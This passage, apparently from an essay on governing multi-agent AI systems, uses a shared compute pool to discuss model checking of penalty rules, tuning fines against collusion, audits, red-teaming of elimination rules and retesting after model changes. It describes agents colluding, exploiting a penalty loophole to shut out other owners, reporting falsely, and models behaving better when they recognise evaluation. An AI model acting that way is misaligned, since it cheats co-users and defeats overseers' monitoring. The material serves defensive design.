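Synthetify's attacker tested whether anyone was paying attention, and the pool's owners can do the same. One owner submits a harmless proposal at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, without warning the others, and records how long it takes a person at each company to open it. Few audits would cover this, and the test takes almost no effort.

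### Following every path through a graph

A governance graph has few enough states that a program can examine all of them. A model checker follows every path through a description of a system and reports any path that breaks a stated property. The *Institutional AI* framework paper lists three properties to verify: the states cover all the relevant kinds of conduct, the signals reliably trigger the right moves, and the penalties exceed what agents gain from a breach.

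Some simpler properties are worth checking before these. Every combination of state and signal should lead to exactly one next state. An agent under any penalty should have a way to return to good standing, but no agent should be able to offend, return and offend again without losing anything.

The table shows the pool's penalty ladder with these checks in mind. An active agent with a recent warning faces a harsher penalty than one without, so "active" has to be split into two states. The 90-day period starts from the agent's latest breach.

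| State | Exceeds its limit | Model finds unfair timing | Clean week | 90 days pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | warned, repays the hours | warned, loses nothing | no change | no change |
| Warned | reduced, loses four hours for one | **?** | active on record | cannot happen |
| Active on record | reduced, loses four hours for one | **?** | no change | active |
| Reduced | stays reduced, loses more | stays reduced, loses nothing more | active on record, if it has served its penalty | no change |

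The ladder fails the first check in the two cells with question marks. One of the owners' clauses moves an agent to "reduced" after a second breach within 90 days, and another forbids the interpreter model to move any agent to "reduced". Both clauses made sense when the owners wrote them, but a programmer would have to break one of them.

The second check finds a rarer fault. An agent that owes more than 3,750 hours needs over 90 days to serve its penalty, because it can lose at most half its share each day. The 90-day signal then arrives while the agent's share is still reduced, and the controller ignores it. When the agent returns to "active on record", it keeps its record forever because the signal that would have cleared it has already passed.

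The third check reveals a violation that an agent can repeat without repaying any hours. An active agent books the whole pool overnight without exceeding its limit. The model classifies the timing as unfair, and the agent is warned but has no excess hours to repay. After 90 days without another violation, it returns to "active" and can do the same again. Owner A has six agents, so by using them in turn it can shut the other owners out every 15 days. Moving a repeat offender to "reduced" wouldn't help, because the repayment would be four times its excess hours, and it has none.

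The owners agree to fix the specification. If an agent was in "reduced", the 90 days now start when it leaves. Warnings about timing count against the owner, whichever agent made the bookings. A second warning within 90 days goes to the arbitrator, who may move the agent to "reduced" and deduct the hours it held while other owners' jobs were waiting. Each owner is still allowed one offence without a penalty every 90 days, which the owners accept because the model will sometimes be wrong.

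The graph in the *Institutional AI* market paper seems to contain a similar loop, since its warnings carry no penalty and expire. One published notice put a firm under review from round 5 until round 11, so the firm could have competed until the review ended and then gone back to dividing the market. The published description doesn't make clear whether the earlier warning would still have counted. The paper leaves model checking of such graphs to future work.

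More elaborate checks can cover groups. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes alternating-time temporal logic, a language for stating what a coalition can bring about no matter what everyone else does. The pool's owners could use it to check whether A and B can ever take C's hours without C's consent. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify, a system that treats the language model as a source of unpredictable outputs inside a fixed set of states. A property that holds for every possible output doesn't depend on how the model behaves, and it still holds when somebody replaces the model.

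Such a proof covers only what the description contains. The pool's graph has no state for an agent that arranges bookings over a private message board. The check assumes that a "breach" signal arrives when a breach occurs, so it can't show that the detector works. It also can't show whether a penalty is large enough unless somebody supplies the chance of detection and the gain from a breach. It tests only the properties that somebody wrote down.

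Size also limits exhaustive checking. The pool's twelve agents, with four states each, have about 16.8 million combinations of states. A computer can check that many, but adding every agent's bookings for every hour would make a full check infeasible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, found no study that applied model checking to realistic long tasks, which can involve hundreds of actions. Language models that review plans are easier to use, and in one study they caught up to 90 per cent of the faults. But they provide no guarantees, and a model that produces an unsafe plan may also generate a justification for it.

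### Choosing the numbers

The market experiment used a reasonable procedure for choosing numbers. The researchers began with a small set of candidate institutions, each with its own fines, credits and timing. They ran each one a few times and discarded those that failed to reduce severe collusion. They then tried the best ones on a second family of models, and varied the winner's main settings to see how much each contributed. Finally, they froze the manifest, identified it by its fingerprint and collected new runs for the published comparison.

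The new runs guard against choosing a candidate that did well by chance. Suppose severe collusion occurs in 20 per cent of runs under each of ten candidates, and each candidate is tested in ten runs. The chance that at least one candidate shows no severe collusion is about two in three. But new runs can't show that the same fines would suit another market, because the researchers chose the fines in this one.

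The most important number for the pool is the chance of catching a disguised copy, which the owners can measure by asking the operator to plant some. If the detector finds 10 of 40 planted copies, the best estimate is 25 per cent, but the true figure could easily be between 14 and 40 per cent. The penalty needed to deter a breach would then be between two and a half and seven hours for each hour taken. The owners' choice of four hours is reasonable, but 40 planted copies are too few to confirm it.

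AgentCity has many more parameters to set, and Ruan and Zhang give defaults for most of them. Their budget shows why defaults need checking. In a typical month the system takes in $51,000 and pays out $98,700, so it loses $47,700. Ruan and Zhang write that people can restore the balance by changing the parameters, but even if all the income came from the 2 per cent fee on tasks, that fee would have to almost double. Some of the income comes from penalties, so it falls when agents behave better. Checking the budget takes only arithmetic, so it is a good test to run before any simulation.

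Their paper of April 2026 also describes an experiment in unusual detail. In the main part, 200 agents (60 per cent cooperative, 25 per cent self-interested and 15 per cent adversarial) work through 250 tasks in 200 rounds under four arrangements: no rules, rules in prompts, rules in smart contracts, and contracts with payments and simulated human judges. The researchers run each arrangement ten times. Halfway through each run, they remove 20 of the most reputable agents, add 15 hostile ones and declare one finished piece of work a failure. A second part compares the full system against having no rules, with 50 to 1,000 agents.

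Ruan and Zhang pre-registered the experiment. Before seeing any results, they stated their predictions and what would refute them. For example, they predict that the full system will finish more than 80 per cent of its milestones, and they will count less than 50 per cent as a refutation. This is good practice, though a result of 65 per cent would neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

The plan has some weaknesses. Ruan and Zhang predict that the benefits of governance start to exceed its overhead somewhere between 20 and 50 agents, but the smallest group in the plan has 50. The planned ten runs can reliably detect only differences of at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the reduction in collusion in the market experiment, though large by most standards, was 1.28. The five agents that vote as a bloc will submit identical rankings, which is the easiest kind of coordination to detect.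 Ruan and Zhang also hadn't yet chosen the main language model, the most consequential setting. The April paper leaves all results to a companion paper.

### When a better rule helps more than a better model

If a collective performs badly, its owners can change the rules or buy a better model. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, compared the two. Each experiment set a small model with a rule against a larger model without it. It also included a version in which the rule's source of information was broken. If a rule helps just as much with broken information, the improvement must come from something else, such as tidier formatting. Han therefore measured

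Γ = τ⁺ − τ⁻

where τ⁺ is the improvement from the rule when its information is good and τ⁻ is the improvement when the information is broken.

In one experiment, each of 16 cards held a clue to which of 12 answers was correct, and no agent saw enough cards to work out the answer. A rule divided the cards among four agents, checked each agent's report against the cards it had seen, and put the valid clues into a shared table. A model with 8 billion parameters then scored 58 percentage points higher than a model with 70 billion that had the same number of calls but no table. When the rule covered only some of the cards, the small model's accuracy fell, to 26 per cent in the least complete version.

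The rule also helped when several reports repeated the same mistake. Checking them against the original records put the small model 68 points ahead of the large one. In a separate test, checking reports against the record scored 50 points higher than accepting any correctly formatted report.

Han tested audits in a simulation where agents followed programmed strategies and some gained by reporting falsely. Auditing a tenth of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent, which was 13.5 points better than giving the agents more ability without audits. But if an audit couldn't reveal a false report, none of the four levels of penalty helped. When Han gave Llama and Mistral models the same opportunity to lie, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so that test doesn't show that audits deter language models.

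These tasks favour rules, since Han designed each one around a fault that a rule could repair. More usefully, Han also shows that this advantage can disappear. Stronger models were given three other tasks in which they could work out the rule's content for themselves. DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited a lot from the rule and Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited somewhat, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing in any of the three.

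For the pool, this suggests checking what the interpreter is allowed to consider before paying for a better interpreter. A more capable model would still miss A and B taking turns to fill the evenings if it could compare only bookings by the same owner's agents. Letting the current model compare everybody's bookings would probably help more.

### Changing one rule at a time

Red-teaming usually means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) applied the idea to the rules around AI agents. Three agents held 12 units of resources between them and had up to three rounds to contribute enough to a common fund. Chen kept the agents and their task the same and changed only the rule that determined which agent would be eliminated if a round fell short. Elimination stood for something like a shutdown or a cut in computing time.

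Chen tested five rules on seven models in 228 situations, for a total of 33,924 games. The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated for four of the models.

| Who goes if a round falls short | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end, then everyone | 0 | 0 | 23 | 41 |
| One agent at random | 18 | 21 | 40 | 16 |
| One agent chosen by vote | 35 | 47 | 76 | 18 |
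| The poorest agent | 19 | 46 | 71 | 48 |
| The richest agent | 42 | 58 | 37 | 9 |

Waiting until the end was the safest rule for six of the seven models but the second worst for Gemini 3 Pro. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the worst for four of the other models. An owner who tested the rules on one model and then deployed another could have picked almost the worst rule available. The only warning that held for every model was that eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule in any of the 228 situations.

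The wording of that rule changed the agents' behaviour even though the payoffs were identical. In single-round games, GPT-5.1 agents let the poorest agent be eliminated 81 per cent of the time when the text said the poorest would be eliminated, and 22 per cent when it left this out. Without that statement, the figure rose to 65 per cent in three-round games, because the agents could infer the rule from the first elimination.

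The owners could easily have adopted such a rule for the pool. They might have let the smallest owner's jobs stop first when processors failed, since this disrupts the fewest agents. A and B would then have had little reason to save capacity, knowing that C would bear the loss. The owners' definition of a share avoids this by spreading the loss over all twelve agents.

In Chen's simple game, the agents can't talk, and an agent that loses anything loses everything. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to a real pool, but the owners can use the same method. They can replay a week of jobs with the same agents, change one clause, and attribute any difference in the results to that clause.

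### After a change of model

All the models in these experiments are out of date, so the owners need to know which results will still hold for newer models. Results about the specification's text will, because a missing cell in the penalty table stays missing whichever model runs, and more capable agents would not make AgentCity's budget balance. Results about guards should also hold, as long as every route to the forbidden action passes through the guard. In the POLIS experiments, the guard that read the original permission stopped every model, while use of the loophole in the other guard varied widely between models.

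Results about how agents respond to a rule are much less durable. In Chen's table, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, with more eliminations under four of the five rules and more than twice as many when the poorest agent was eliminated. The best and worst rules stayed the same, so a ranking of rules may stay valid longer than the elimination counts. The market experiment's fines also need new tests, because agents' responses to them may change between models.

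A rule can also become unnecessary, as some of Han's did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That isn't always a reason to remove it. A shared table of checked reports lets an owner see what a decision was based on, even if the model would have reached the same decision without it.

Chen recommends repeating the tests after any change to the model, the prompt, the rule or the resources. This takes many runs. Suppose agents break a rule on 5 per cent of simulated days with the old model. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 15 per cent with the new one, the owners need about 140 simulated days with each model, so ten days without a violation would be weak evidence that the rate had not risen.

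Agents may also behave better in a simulation than in the pool. The *Institutional AI* framework paper warns that models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being evaluated. The owners therefore run part of the test during ordinary operation, where the operator plants a few disguised copies and tempting gaps in the schedule each month. Before changing its agents' model, an owner has to announce the change and run the 140 days.

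A developer may change a model that runs on its servers without announcing it. So every Monday the operator gives the interpreter the same 50 old cases. If more than three rulings differ from the previous week's, the interpreter's new findings go to the arbitrator until the owners have retested the interpreter.
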